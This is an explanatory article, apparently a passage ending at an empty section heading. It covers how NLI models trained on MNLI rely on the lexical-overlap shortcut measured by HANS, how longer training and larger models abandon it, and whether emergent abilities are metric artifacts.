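# Shortcut abandonment in natural language inference, U-shaped scaling and emergent abilities

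## What is a shortcut in natural language inference, and how does HANS detect it?

Natural language inference (NLI), also called recognizing textual entailment, is the task of judging whether one sentence, the hypothesis, follows from another, the premise (entailment), conflicts with it (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (2015), which introduced the first large dataset for the task, treats entailment and contradiction as central to all linguistic meaning. NLI also requires little besides understanding. Williams, Nangia and Bowman argued in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (2017) that a system has to handle tense, quantifiers, belief and ambiguity, but doesn't need memory access or long structured output.

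Williams and her co-authors built the Multi-Genre NLI corpus, MNLI, which holds about 433,000 sentence pairs, 392,702 of them for training. They took premises from ten kinds of American English, among them fiction, telephone calls, travel guides and government reports. For each premise a crowdworker wrote three hypotheses: one "definitely correct" given the premise, one that "might be correct" and one "definitely incorrect". These became the entailment, neutral and contradiction pairs, so the three labels are about equally common. For the test and development items, four more workers labelled each pair and the majority decided. The standard is everyday judgment, looser than formal logic. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, give a short MNLI pair for each label:

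| Premise | Hypothesis | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Finally she turned back to him. | She turned to him. | Entailment |
| You outwitted me. | You have never outwitted me. | Contradiction |
| okay well i live in Carrollton | I have a house in Carrollton. | Neutral |

The last pair is neutral because a resident of Carrollton may rent a flat there.

MNLI became one of the most popular tests of language models. Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024) note in *Lost in Inference* that developers of large language models have mostly stopped reporting NLI scores, although NLI datasets still separate stronger models from weaker ones.

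### How a good score can hide a shortcut

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, define shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under harder test conditions. In their toy example, a network is trained to tell stars from moons using pictures in which stars appear only at the top right or bottom left, and moons only at the top left or bottom right. The network learns the positions and ignores the shapes. It still does well on new pictures that follow the same pattern, but its accuracy falls to chance when the positions change.

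The same can happen with sentences. "The judge was paid by the actor" entails "The actor paid the judge". A model could get this right by working out who paid whom, or by checking that every word of the hypothesis occurs in the premise. If the judge and the actor trade places in the premise, the words still match but the entailment is gone. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, built a test set out of such cases. They targeted three shortcuts, which they call heuristics:

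- Lexical overlap: assume that a premise entails any hypothesis made up of its words. The rule fails on "The doctor was paid by the actor" and "The doctor paid the actor", where the passive reverses the roles.
- Subsequence: assume that a premise entails any unbroken run of its words. It fails on "The doctor near the actor danced" and "The actor danced", because the doctor did the dancing.
- Constituent: assume that a premise entails any complete phrase or clause in its grammatical tree. It fails on "If the artist slept, the actor ran" and "The artist slept", because "if" leaves open whether the artist slept.

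Lexical overlap is the broadest of the three rules because every constituent is also a subsequence, and every subsequence consists of words from the premise.

A model trained on MNLI can be expected to learn these rules because they usually give the right label. McCoy and his co-authors counted the training pairs to which each rule applies. The lexical overlap rule is right for 2,158 pairs and wrong for 261 (about 89% right), the subsequence rule is right for 1,274 and wrong for 72 (about 95%), and the constituent rule is right for 1,004 and wrong for 58 (about 95%). Even the 261 exceptions are weak evidence against the overlap rule. In 133 of them, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks ("I don't care", "I care"), and a model can handle those with a separate rule about negation while keeping the overlap rule.

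The counts also show why MNLI accuracy is a poor test for the shortcut. Pairs with complete word overlap make up 0.6% of the training set, and the 261 exceptions make up less than 0.07%. If the test set has similar proportions, a model that got every exception wrong would lose less than a tenth of a percentage point in accuracy.

### The construction of HANS

HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems) consists almost entirely of pairs with complete overlap, half of them exceptions, a mix that MNLI lacks. A program generated the pairs from templates, which are sentence frames with open slots. One template for the subsequence rule has the premise "The [noun 1] [preposition] the [noun 2] [verb]" and the hypothesis "The [noun 2] [verb]". Filling the slots gives, for example, "The lawyer by the actor ran" and "The actor ran".

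HANS has 30 templates, ten for each of its three heuristics. The heuristic gives the right answer on five of the ten and the wrong answer on the other five. Some templates come in several versions, for instance with a modifier on the subject or on the object. Each template supplies 1,000 items, for a total of 30,000. Half are entailment items, where the heuristics are right, and half are non-entailment items, where they are wrong. The items for a broad heuristic exclude those that a narrower one covers. For example, the hypothesis in a lexical overlap item is never an unbroken run of words from the premise.

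McCoy and his colleagues also tried to rule out other explanations for a wrong answer. They chose a core vocabulary in which any noun can plausibly be the subject of any verb, or the object of any transitive verb. This excludes pairs such as "The student read the book" and "The book read the student", which a model could solve by noticing that the hypothesis is absurd. They used only verbs that occur at least 50 times in the MNLI training set in each grammatical pattern the item requires.

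This control makes HANS repetitive. The thousand items from one template test the same construction, so HANS is closer to 30 questions, each asked a thousand times in different words, than to 30,000 independent questions. A model that masters one construction can gain more than three percentage points at once.

### Why following the shortcut gives exactly 50%

A model that always follows the lexical overlap rule answers "entailment" to every item in HANS, because every hypothesis consists of words from its premise. It scores 100% on the entailment half and 0% on the non-entailment half. The halves are equal in size, so its overall accuracy is 50%.

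If a model answers "entailment" with the same probability *q* on every item, its expected accuracy is *q* on the entailment half and 1 − *q* on the non-entailment half. The average is also (*q* + 1 − *q*) / 2 = 1/2, for any *q*. A tendency to favour one label regardless of the item, known as a response bias, therefore raises accuracy on one half by as much as it lowers it on the other.

MNLI has three labels, entailment, neutral and contradiction, but HANS has only entailment and non-entailment because the line between neutral and contradiction was often unclear for its sentences. For example, "The judge helped the actor" leaves open whether the actor helped the judge, which suggests neutral, but a listener would normally take it to imply that the actor did not, which suggests contradiction. McCoy and his colleagues therefore took the model's highest-scoring label out of the three and counted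 both neutral and contradiction as non-entailment. *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?* (2025) still uses this convention for a version of Meta's language model Llama-2 trained on MNLI.

Merging neutral and contradiction into non-entailment before choosing the top label, rather than after, can change the answer. If a model gives an item 40% entailment, 30% neutral and 30% contradiction, its top label is entailment, but merging first gives 60% non-entailment. The order made little difference for the models of 2019, because they almost always put more than half of the probability on a single label. Merging the two labels before training also gave similar results.

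The mapping strongly affects the scores of a model that guesses. A model that picks each of the three labels equally often scores about 33% on the entailment half and 67% on the non-entailment half, because two of the three labels map to non-entailment.

| Way of answering | Entailment half | Non-entailment half | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always follows lexical overlap | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Always answers non-entailment | 0% | 100% | 50% |
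| Guesses between two labels | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Guesses among three labels | 33% | 67% | 50% |
| Judges every pair correctly | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Bhargava, Drozd and Rogers (2021), in *Generalization in NLI*, point out that a random model favours non-entailment, and they report the average of the scores on the two halves. Averaging cancels this bias, but it also gives the same score to a model that guesses and a model that follows the shortcut perfectly. Only the separate scores distinguish the two, because a model that has learned nothing about NLI scores far higher on the non-entailment half than one that has learned the shortcut.

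### The result of 2019

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen tested four models, all trained on MNLI. Three seemed likely to favour one heuristic each because of how they represent sentences. DA (Decomposable Attention) matches up the words of the two sentences and ignores their order, ESIM reads the words in sequence, and SPINN works from a grammatical tree. The fourth was BERT, which Google's researchers had pre-trained on a large body of text, partly by having it fill in hidden words. It was then fine-tuned (trained further, for a shorter time) on MNLI. In the table, each overall HANS figure is the mean of the figures for its six equal parts.

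| Model | MNLI | HANS, entailment half | Non-entailment: lexical overlap | Non-entailment: subsequence | Non-entailment: constituent | HANS overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DA | 72% | 99% | 1% | 2% | 3% | 50% |
| ESIM | 77% | 99% | 1% | 2% | 1% | 50% |
| SPINN | 67% | 95% | 2% | 6% | 11% | 51% |
| BERT | 84% | 97% | 16% | 4% | 16% | 55% |

Guessing cannot produce this pattern. DA and ESIM come within a few points of the shortcut's prediction in every column. BERT departs from it in places. Its best lexical overlap template involves conjunctions, as in "The doctors saw the presidents and the tourists" and "The presidents saw the tourists", where it was right on 39% of the non-entailed items. That figure alone overstates how well BERT handled conjunctions, because part of the apparent success came from answering "entailment" less often whenever a conjunction was present. It gave that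 answer for 61% of the non-entailed conjunctions but also for only 77% of the entailed ones, against 98% or more on the other entailed overlap templates. On plain swaps of subject and object ("The senators mentioned the artist", "The artist mentioned the senators"), BERT scored 0%.

People find HANS items harder than MNLI items. Crowdworkers who answered every control question correctly averaged 76% on a sample of HANS, and three linguists averaged 97%. The crowdworkers did about equally well on entailed items (75%) and non-entailed ones (77%), so their mistakes, unlike the models', do not seem to come from a shortcut.

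The evidence suggests that BERT was capable of judging these pairs correctly. Yoav Goldberg had already shown that the same version of BERT does well at matching verbs with their subjects, which takes some grasp of which noun is the subject. McCoy and his colleagues then added 30,000 new items from the HANS templates to the training data, about 8% of the size of MNLI. BERT's accuracy rose to 100% on all six parts of HANS, and its MNLI accuracy stayed at about 84%. DA, which has no access to word order, still scored only 26% on the non-entailed overlap items.

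A model could also reach 100% by memorizing the templates, so the researchers repeated the training with some templates left out. BERT got 97% on non-entailed items with prepositional phrases, a template it had not seen in training. But when the added data included non-entailed passives and no entailed ones, its accuracy on entailed passives fell from 100% to 0%. It had apparently learned another shortcut, treating a passive premise as a sign of non-entailment. On non-entailed pairs from a separate set of sentences about comparisons, by Ishita Dasgupta and colleagues, the added training raised accuracy from 28% to 73% for short sentences but only from 26% to 33% for long ones. BERT could evidently learn to answer against the overlap rule, but what it learned carried over unevenly to new constructions.

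In *UNMASK* (2026), BERT-base still reaches only 52.4% on HANS after ordinary fine-tuning. Some other models do much better. Bhargava and colleagues found that accuracy stayed near 50% across the four smallest BERT models but reached 82% for RoBERTa-large, a bigger relative of BERT. A flat stretch followed by a climb resembles an emergent ability, which *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines as one that smaller models lack and larger ones have. However, *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) traces such jumps to the choice of metric. If accuracy on the non-entailment half recovers after its fall from 67% to near zero, the pattern would instead resemble U-shaped scaling, in which performance drops as models grow and then rises again, as described in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*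 (Wei, Kim and colleagues, 2022). Does the late rise on HANS mark a range of scale in which models start to tell entailed pairs from non-entailed ones, or does it come from the way accuracy counts their answers?

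## When does accuracy on HANS stay flat, and when does it rise?

Researchers documented the late rise in HANS accuracy mainly between 2020 and 2022, using BERT and closely related models. They varied model size and the number of fine-tuning epochs (full passes through the training data). HANS accuracy rises as either one increases, but it first stays flat over a range in which MNLI accuracy can improve substantially. The largest of these models had about 355 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). Experiments from 2025 and 2026 use models up to ninety times that size.

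### Larger models

Bhargava and colleagues fine-tuned ten models from three families: BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT. RoBERTa has the same architecture as BERT but was pretrained on about ten times as much text. ALBERT reuses the same parameters in several layers, which keeps its parameter count low. The researchers fine-tuned each model with both the standard trainer from Hugging Face's Transformers library and a trainer they wrote themselves. The figures are percentages, averaged over at least three runs.

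| Model | Parameters | MNLI, standard trainer | HANS, standard trainer | MNLI, own trainer | HANS, own trainer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-tiny | 4.4M | 64.5 | 50.0 | 67.4 | 50.0 |
| BERT-mini | 11.3M | 72.3 | 51.0 | 76.3 | 52.3 |
| BERT-small | 29.1M | 76.5 | 50.4 | 78.4 | 51.1 |
| BERT-medium | 41.7M | 79.6 | 51.0 | 80.0 | 52.0 |
| BERT-base | 110M | 83.7 | 54.0 | 84.0 | 69.0 |
| BERT-large | 340M | 85.9 | 72.0 | 86.5 | 77.8 |
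| ALBERT-base | 11M | 83.1 | 66.6 | 84.2 | 69.2 |
| ALBERT-large | 17M | 85.1 | 70.6 | 85.5 | 70.5 |
| RoBERTa-base | 125M | 87.5 | 73.1 | 87.5 | 77.7 |
| RoBERTa-large | 355M | 90.3 | 80.0 | 90.0 | 82.1 |

BERT-medium has nearly ten times as many parameters as BERT-tiny. With the standard trainer, it scores 15 points higher on MNLI but only one point higher on HANS. BERT-base scores three points higher than BERT-medium on HANS. BERT-large scores 18 points higher than BERT-base on HANS, but only two points higher on MNLI. Bhargava and colleagues concluded that size helps "only past a certain threshold".

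The table has no BERT models between 42 and 110 million parameters, or between 110 and 340 million. The entire rise in accuracy therefore occurs over two steps, each of which roughly triples the model's size. Accuracy could rise smoothly between those sizes and still look like a jump in the table.

### What moves the turning point

The number of parameters alone does not determine when accuracy on HANS starts to rise. ALBERT-base and BERT-mini both have about 11 million parameters, but ALBERT-base scores 67% and BERT-mini 51%. This is partly because ALBERT uses each parameter several times, so it does more computation than its parameter count suggests.

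MNLI accuracy is no better as a predictor of HANS accuracy. With the standard trainer, ALBERT-base and BERT-base score within a point of each other on MNLI but 13 points apart on HANS, where their ranking is reversed.

Pre-training also affects accuracy on HANS. RoBERTa-base is barely larger than BERT-base but scores 73% against 54%, and it matches BERT-large with about a third of the parameters. Bhargava and colleagues noted that RoBERTa may be a better kind of model, or this particular RoBERTa may just happen to be better than this particular BERT.

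The strongest evidence against a fixed threshold comes from comparing the two training programs. BERT-base scores 54% with the standard trainer and 69% with the other program, while its MNLI accuracy stays at 84%. The big jump comes between BERT-base and BERT-large with the standard trainer, but one size earlier, between BERT-medium and BERT-base, with the other program. Both programs used the same architecture, the same optimizer (the procedure that adjusts the parameters) and similar learning rates. The researchers did not identify the cause, but they suggested that batch size, the number of examples per update, might explain why their own trainer gave more variable results. Published HANS scores for ordinary BERT-base already ranged from 50.0% to 62.5%, and the random seed accounts for some of that spread.

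Whether a pre-trained network stays on the flat part of the HANS curve or rises well above it also depends on how many of its parameters fine-tuning can change. Bhargava and colleagues tried adapters, which are small trainable modules inserted into each layer while the pre-trained parameters stay fixed. RoBERTa-base with adapters scored 86% on MNLI, about a point below full fine-tuning, but only 57% on HANS, 16 points below full fine-tuning. BERT-large with adapters also scored 57% on HANS, compared with 72% with full fine-tuning. These were single runs, but the losses on HANS are several times larger than the usual spread between runs of those models.

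### Longer fine-tuning

Three or four epochs are usually enough for MNLI, but Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020) trained for 20 in *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*. BERT-base stopped improving on MNLI after about epoch 3, but its HANS accuracy kept rising until about epoch 10. Averaged over five runs, it reached 62.5% on HANS, compared with about 55% in the 2019 experiments. BERT-large reached 71.4%, RoBERTa-base 74.1% and RoBERTa-large 77.1%. BERT-base without pre-training stayed at 49.9%.

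The choice of training epoch complicates the comparison of models by size. Researchers usually keep the version of a model that does best on held-out MNLI examples, as Tu and colleagues did. After epoch 3, MNLI accuracy is nearly level while HANS accuracy is still climbing, so small fluctuations in MNLI accuracy decide which epoch they keep. Two teams could follow the same rule, keep versions from a few epochs apart, and report quite different HANS scores for the same model.

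Tu and colleagues traced the slow rise to rare training examples that contradict the overlap shortcut. They found 727 of them in MNLI, less than 0.2% of the training set. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen had counted 261, and *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?* gives 241. Tu and colleagues probably found more because they matched words more loosely. By any of these counts, a model gets very little evidence against the shortcut in one epoch.

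BERT-base also learned such pairs late. For non-entailment pairs in which at least 80% of the hypothesis words occur in the premise, the training loss (the measure of error that training reduces) took more than 15 epochs to approach zero. Accuracy on held-out pairs of this kind levelled off around epoch 10, compared with about epoch 5 for MNLI as a whole.

To test whether the counterexamples cause the rise, Tu and colleagues ranked the neutral and contradiction pairs by word overlap and removed those with the most overlap first. HANS accuracy fell as they removed more. Once the removed pairs made up 6.4% of the training data, most of the pre-trained models were close to 50%, no better than models without pre-training. RoBERTa-large remained slightly more accurate than the others. Removing the same number of randomly chosen pairs did not change HANS accuracy.

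The 6.4% cut removed about 25,000 pairs, far more than the 727 with complete overlap. The experiment therefore shows that the models need non-entailment pairs with high overlap, but not that the 727 are enough. The researchers concluded that pre-training helps a model generalize from a few counterexamples but does not let it extrapolate to patterns absent from training.

A more recent experiment on a larger model supports the same conclusion. In *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?*, Zhang and Pavlick fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama-2 on artificial data in which every entailment pair had complete word overlap and no other pair did. The models' accuracy on HANS items with overlap but no entailment dropped towards zero.

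The counterexamples also help explain why HANS accuracy does not rise evenly. About 85% of the 727 are of the lexical overlap type, and that is where the models of Tu and colleagues did best:

| Model | Lexical overlap items | Constituent items | Subsequence items |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 75.8% | 59.1% | 52.7% |
| RoBERTa-base | 88.5% | 70.0% | 63.9% |

BERT-base's overall score of 62.5% thus averages one part of HANS where accuracy had clearly risen and another where it had hardly changed. Adding other datasets of sentence pairs to the training mix raised the overall score to 68.2%, but nearly all of the gain came from lexical overlap items, where accuracy rose to 89.5%. Accuracy on subsequence items stayed at 53%. The added datasets did not improve RoBERTa-base's overall score.

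### Early and late in fine-tuning

*Lexical Generalization Improves with Larger Models and Longer Training* (Bandel, Goldberg and Elazar, 2022) varied both model size and training length. They fine-tuned five sizes of BERT and two of RoBERTa on MNLI, and compared each model after one epoch ("early") and after six ("late"). They ran every model six times, with different seeds and two learning rates, and reported the median. They tested on only the lexical overlap third of HANS (10,000 items), so their scores are not directly comparable with scores on the whole set.

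They measured reliance on the shortcut with the HEUR score, which is accuracy on the entailment half minus accuracy on the non-entailment half. A model that always follows the shortcut scores 100 (100 − 0), and one that does equally well on both halves scores 0.

Because the halves are equal in size, HEUR depends only on how often a model answers "entailment". If *E* and *N* are the accuracies on the entailment and non-entailment halves, in percent, the model gives that answer on *E* percent of the entailed items and on 100 − *N* percent of the others. Its overall share of "entailment" answers is *s* = (*E* + 100 − *N*) / 2, which gives

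HEUR = *E* − *N* = 2*s* − 100.

A model that answers "entailment" on 80% of the items has a HEUR of 60, regardless of which items they are. Overall accuracy, the mean of *E* and *N*, can stay flat while HEUR falls.

In the table, the last column is the mean of the two halves. All other figures are medians from Bandel and colleagues.

| Model | Epochs | MNLI | Entailment half | Non-entailment half | HEUR | Mean of halves |
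|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-tiny | 1 | 64.0 | 99.9 | 0.2 | 99.7 | 50.1 |
| BERT-tiny | 6 | 68.6 | 97.6 | 2.7 | 94.9 | 50.2 |
| BERT-mini | 1 | 71.8 | 95.1 | 3.8 | 91.3 | 49.5 |
| BERT-mini | 6 | 76.0 | 63.7 | 35.3 | 28.4 | 49.5 |
| BERT-medium | 1 | 79.0 | 84.6 | 13.4 | 71.2 | 49.0 |
| BERT-medium | 6 | 81.0 | 70.8 | 33.7 | 37.1 | 52.3 |
| BERT-base | 1 | 83.8 | 97.3 | 3.6 | 93.7 | 50.5 |
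| BERT-base | 6 | 84.5 | 62.0 | 43.5 | 18.5 | 52.8 |
| BERT-large | 1 | 84.9 | 91.1 | 27.6 | 63.5 | 59.4 |
| BERT-large | 6 | 85.8 | 82.6 | 68.0 | 14.6 | 75.3 |
| RoBERTa-base | 1 | 85.9 | 99.4 | 9.7 | 89.7 | 54.6 |
| RoBERTa-base | 6 | 87.1 | 98.0 | 76.8 | 21.2 | 87.4 |
| RoBERTa-large | 1 | 87.8 | 99.8 | 81.4 | 18.4 | 90.6 |
| RoBERTa-large | 6 | 89.3 | 99.6 | 92.4 | 4.2 | 96.0 |

The early rows for BERT-mini and BERT-medium may contain an error. The original table also lists the change in HEUR between epochs 1 and 6, and for these two models the listed changes match the scores only if their early HEUR scores are swapped.

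Bandel and colleagues concluded from these results that models tend to adopt the overlap shortcut early in fine-tuning and abandon it later. HEUR falls in all seven models, by 75 points in BERT-base, while MNLI accuracy changes by at most two points in the five most accurate. How much training a model needs to abandon the shortcut depends on its size and pre-training. RoBERTa-large gets 81% of the non-entailment half right after one epoch, while BERT-tiny gets only 3% right after six.

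There is less evidence for the "adopt" half of the claim. The NLI table starts after epoch 1, when most of the models already follow the shortcut closely, so it doesn't show them picking it up. They must have done so during the first epoch, since the layer that outputs the labels starts with random values. In a few cases from another task, reading comprehension, HEUR had not fallen between the early and late checkpoints, so the researchers also checked it midway through epoch 1. It was clearly higher then, which suggests that those models adopted the shortcut and partly dropped it before the first measurement.

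The table shows two rather different changes that both count as abandoning the shortcut. RoBERTa-base gained 67 points on the non-entailment half and lost about one on the entailment half. BERT-base gained 40 points on the non-entailment half but lost 35 on the entailment half. Its mean rose by only two points, so its lower HEUR is weak evidence that it got better at inference. BERT-mini's mean did not change, although its HEUR fell by 63 points.

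BERT-base's accuracy on HANS again depended heavily on the setup. On the same part of HANS, it averaged 53% after six epochs in this study and 76% after the longer training used by Tu and colleagues, though its MNLI accuracy was 84.5% in both.

Bandel and colleagues suspected that larger models need fewer passes over the counterexamples because of their pre-training. They used a group of other language models to rank 3,000 sentences from new Wikipedia articles by probability, then measured how well BERT and RoBERTa predicted the words. On the most probable fifth, the large version of BERT improved on the base version by 4%, and the large RoBERTa by 8%. On the least probable fifth, the improvements were 15% and 33%. The greater improvement on unusual text fits the idea that larger models learn more from rare training examples, but the support is indirect because an unusual sentence is not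 the same as a rare combination of overlap and label.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

Recent work reproduces the flat part of the curve. Min, Yang and Wein (2025), in *When Does Meaning Backfire?*, fine-tuned BERT-base for three epochs with ten seeds and got 84% on MNLI and 52% on HANS. Their models answered "entailment" on 94.7% of HANS items, which corresponds to a HEUR of about 89 on the full set. The BERT-base model in *UNMASK*, which scored 52.4% on HANS overall, got 9.5% of the non-entailed overlap items right.

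The flat stretch still appears in much larger models. In *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two language models on a small subset of MNLI using LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones fixed.

| Model | MNLI | HANS, entailment half | HANS, non-entailment half | HANS overall |
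|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92.0% | 99.9% | 39.2% | 69.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 92.8% | 99.2% | 45.1% | 72.2% |

Both models have about twenty times as many parameters as RoBERTa-large and do better on MNLI, but they score eight to ten points lower on HANS than RoBERTa-large did in 2021. Their errors fall almost entirely on the half of HANS where the shortcut fails. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size, because RoBERTa-large's training used all of MNLI and could update all of the model's parameters.

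With even less data, increasing model size raises HANS accuracy only a little. Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025), in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, fine-tuned two families of models on just 128 MNLI examples, also with LoRA. In the OPT family, HANS accuracy rose from 51.7% at 2.7 billion parameters to 59.3% at 30 billion. In the OLMo 2 family, it was 52.7% at 7 billion, 51.3% at 13 billion and 61.5% at 32 billion. The two largest models scored 87% to 89% on a version of MNLI where guessing gives 50%. The standard deviation of their HANS scores across three runs was six or seven points, so the upward trend is uncertain. One possible reason for the low scores is that MNLI has only 727 counterexamples, so a random sample of 128 pairs would contain about 0.25 of them on average.

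A late rise also appears when the amount of training data grows and the model stays the same. Kannangara and Dutta (2026), in *Do Student LLMs Inherit OOD Robustness?*, studied distillation, in which a small "student" model learns to imitate a larger "teacher". With ordinary distillation, both of their students scored about 82% on MNLI and 52% on HANS. They then used their own method, which adds paraphrases of every training example and gives more weight to examples where the teacher's answer stays the same across the paraphrases. With that method they varied the number of original MNLI examples:

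| MNLI examples | DeBERTa-v3 student: MNLI | DeBERTa-v3 student: HANS | Qwen 2.5 student: MNLI | Qwen 2.5 student: HANS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 83.3% | 52.0% | 81.9% | 53.2% |
| 8,000 | 84.3% | 52.4% | 82.7% | 54.1% |
| 10,000 | 84.8% | 60.8% | 83.5% | 59.1% |
| 30,000 | 86.4% | 62.6% | 85.0% | 60.3% |
| 50,000 | 87.4% | 68.2% | 85.6% | 66.2% |

MNLI accuracy rises smoothly, while HANS accuracy barely changes up to 8,000 examples and then jumps by five to eight points at 10,000. Some of that jump may be noise. In another experiment in the same paper, students with an MNLI accuracy of 84.8% scored between 56% and 58% on HANS, depending on how many paraphrases the researchers used. The gain of 13 to 16 points from 5,000 to 50,000 examples is too large to be explained by noise. It could come from more counterexamples, the extra training steps that a larger dataset usually brings, or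 both.

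## Why are some emergent abilities said to be artifacts of the metric?

On HANS, accuracy stays near 50% across several model sizes and then climbs. Wei and colleagues collected curves of this shape from much larger language models. They usually measured scale by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training. They call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so they argue that nobody could have predicted it by extending the trend from the smaller models.

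One example is Word in Context, a test of word meaning. Each item has two sentences that share a word, and the model has to decide whether the word means the same in both, so guessing scores 50%. OpenAI's GPT-3 (175 billion parameters) and DeepMind's Chinchilla (70 billion) did no better than chance with one worked example in the prompt. GPT-3's developers suspected that the cause was the model's design, which processes text only from left to right, and suggested training a model that processes it in both directions. Google's PaLM later beat chance with the same left-to-right design, at 540 billion parameters and about eight times GPT-3's training compute.

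MMLU, a set of four-option exam questions on 57 subjects, gave a similar curve. Three model families did no better than guessing at around 10 billion parameters but scored far above chance at 70 to 280 billion.

Entailment tasks differ in how performance changes with model scale. Two of the co-authors sorted the 210 tasks in BIG-Bench, a crowdsourced collection of tests, by the shape of their scaling curves. They classed "analytic entailment" as emergent and "entailed polarity" as smoothly improving. On "presuppositions as NLI", no model did better than chance.

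The scale at which an ability appears also varies between model families. On 14 BIG-Bench tasks, a PaLM model with 62 billion parameters beat chance, while GPT-3 and Google's 137-billion-parameter LaMDA did not. Wei and colleagues suggested that better training data and differences in architecture might explain this.

### How smooth improvement can look like a jump

In 2023, Schaeffer and colleagues questioned whether the change in these curves is sharp and whether the scale at which it occurs is unpredictable. They proposed that the models improve smoothly and that the scoring rule makes this improvement look like a jump.

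The argument starts with single tokens, the words or pieces of words that a language model predicts one at a time. Suppose that the loss on the correct token, ℓ, falls smoothly as the number of parameters *N* grows, for example as a power law:

ℓ(*N*) = (*N*/*c*)^α, with *c* > 0 and α < 0.

The model then gives the correct token a probability of *p* = e^(−ℓ), which rises smoothly towards 1. Now suppose that the full answer has *L* tokens and that the test counts it as correct only if every token is right. If errors on different tokens are independent, then

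accuracy = *p*^*L*.

For an answer of ten tokens, this gives:

| Chance that each token is right | Chance that all ten are right | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 5 |
| 80% | 11% | 2 |
| 90% | 35% | 1 |
| 95% | 60% | 0.5 |
| 99% | 90% | 0.1 |

Raising per-token accuracy from 50% to 80% adds 11 points to accuracy on the whole answer. Raising it from 80% to 99%, a smaller improvement, adds about 80 points. The last column, *L*(1 − *p*), falls in proportion to the per-token error. Schaeffer and colleagues use a similar measure called token edit distance, the number of token additions, deletions or replacements needed to turn the model's answer into the correct one.

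On a logarithmic axis of model size, a longer answer moves the curve to the right without making it steeper. Since *p*^*L* = e^(−*L*ℓ), asking for ten tokens instead of one has the same effect as multiplying the loss by ten. If each tenfold increase in model size halves the loss, a model needs to be about 2,000 times larger to do as well on ten tokens as on one. More of the models that researchers have tested therefore fall on the flat early part of the ten-token curve.

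Small test sets make that part look even flatter. A model with a true accuracy of 0.1% has a 90% chance of getting nothing right on a test of 100 questions, and its score of 0% looks like a complete lack of the ability. Testing only a few large models makes the rise in accuracy look more sudden, because the graph leaves out the model sizes with intermediate accuracy.

Errors on different tokens are not really independent, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge. But the argument holds without the exact formula, as long as performance on each token improves smoothly and the score requires many tokens to be right at once.

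### Arithmetic, BIG-Bench and images

GPT-3's arithmetic was one of the best-known examples of emergence. Schaeffer and colleagues tested four sizes of the model, from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, on multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit numbers. As model size increased, accuracy on four- or five-digit answers stayed near zero and then jumped. But when they scored the same outputs by token edit distance, performance improved smoothly with size. They also generated more test questions and found that even the smallest model was above chance. Accuracy fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, as *p*^*L* predicts.

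This is good evidence about arithmetic, because only the scoring changed, not the outputs. But the experiment used just four models, and the largest was 26 times the size of the next, so it could easily miss a sharp change between two sizes.

Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection. They agreed that requiring an exact match could hide gradual progress on long answers. They took three emergent BIG-Bench tasks in which the model writes out its answer and scored them with every metric BIG-Bench provides, including some that give partial credit, and the jumps remained. They added that a strict score for final answers can't explain why the intermediate steps of a solution suddenly become better than chance.

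However, partial credit does not make a score linear. BLEU, one of the metrics Wei and colleagues used, multiplies the shares of matching one-, two-, three- and four-token runs, so the score is zero if any share is zero. Schaeffer and colleagues note that the three-word answer "hello there general" scores zero even against an identical reference, because it contains no run of four. In their simulations, ROUGE-L-Sum, another of these metrics, drops sharply when the error per token rises from 5% to 10%. Their argument therefore predicts jumps under BLEU and ROUGE. They did not analyse BLEURT, a third partial-credit metric on which Wei and colleagues saw a jump.

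Schaeffer and colleagues then looked at BIG-Bench as a whole. If emergence is a property of the models, it should appear under any reasonable metric. For each combination of task, metric and model family, they divided the total change in performance by the typical change between neighbouring model sizes, so a large value indicates a jump. At most five of the 39 preferred metrics produced such jumps. Jason Wei had compiled a list of emergent abilities by hand, and over 92% of them appeared under one of two metrics, exact string match or multiple choice grade, which gives a point if the correct option gets the highest probability.

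The 92% figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because it depends partly on how many tasks use those two metrics. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that BIG-Bench often scores the same task with several metrics, and that the other metrics showed no emergence. They add that with so many combinations of task, metric and model family, some curves will look emergent by chance. They put the number of combinations at about a million, but the figures they give (220 tasks, 40 metrics and 10 model families) multiply to 88,000.

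Finally, they produced jumps on purpose in image models, where nobody had reported emergent abilities:

- Small networks learned to compress and rebuild photographs from the CIFAR100 collection. The average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. The share of photographs with an error below a fixed cutoff stayed near zero and then shot up.
- Transformers, the type of network behind most language models, learned to classify handwritten characters from the Omniglot collection. Accuracy on single characters rose steadily with size, but a score that required three correct answers in a row produced a late jump.
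- Convolutional networks, an older design for images, showed the same effect on handwritten digits when the score required up to five correct answers at once.

These experiments show that a metric can make smooth improvement look like a jump, but they can't show that this happened in any particular language task. That depends on whether the model's underlying improvement on that task was smooth.

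### Multiple choice and the Brier score

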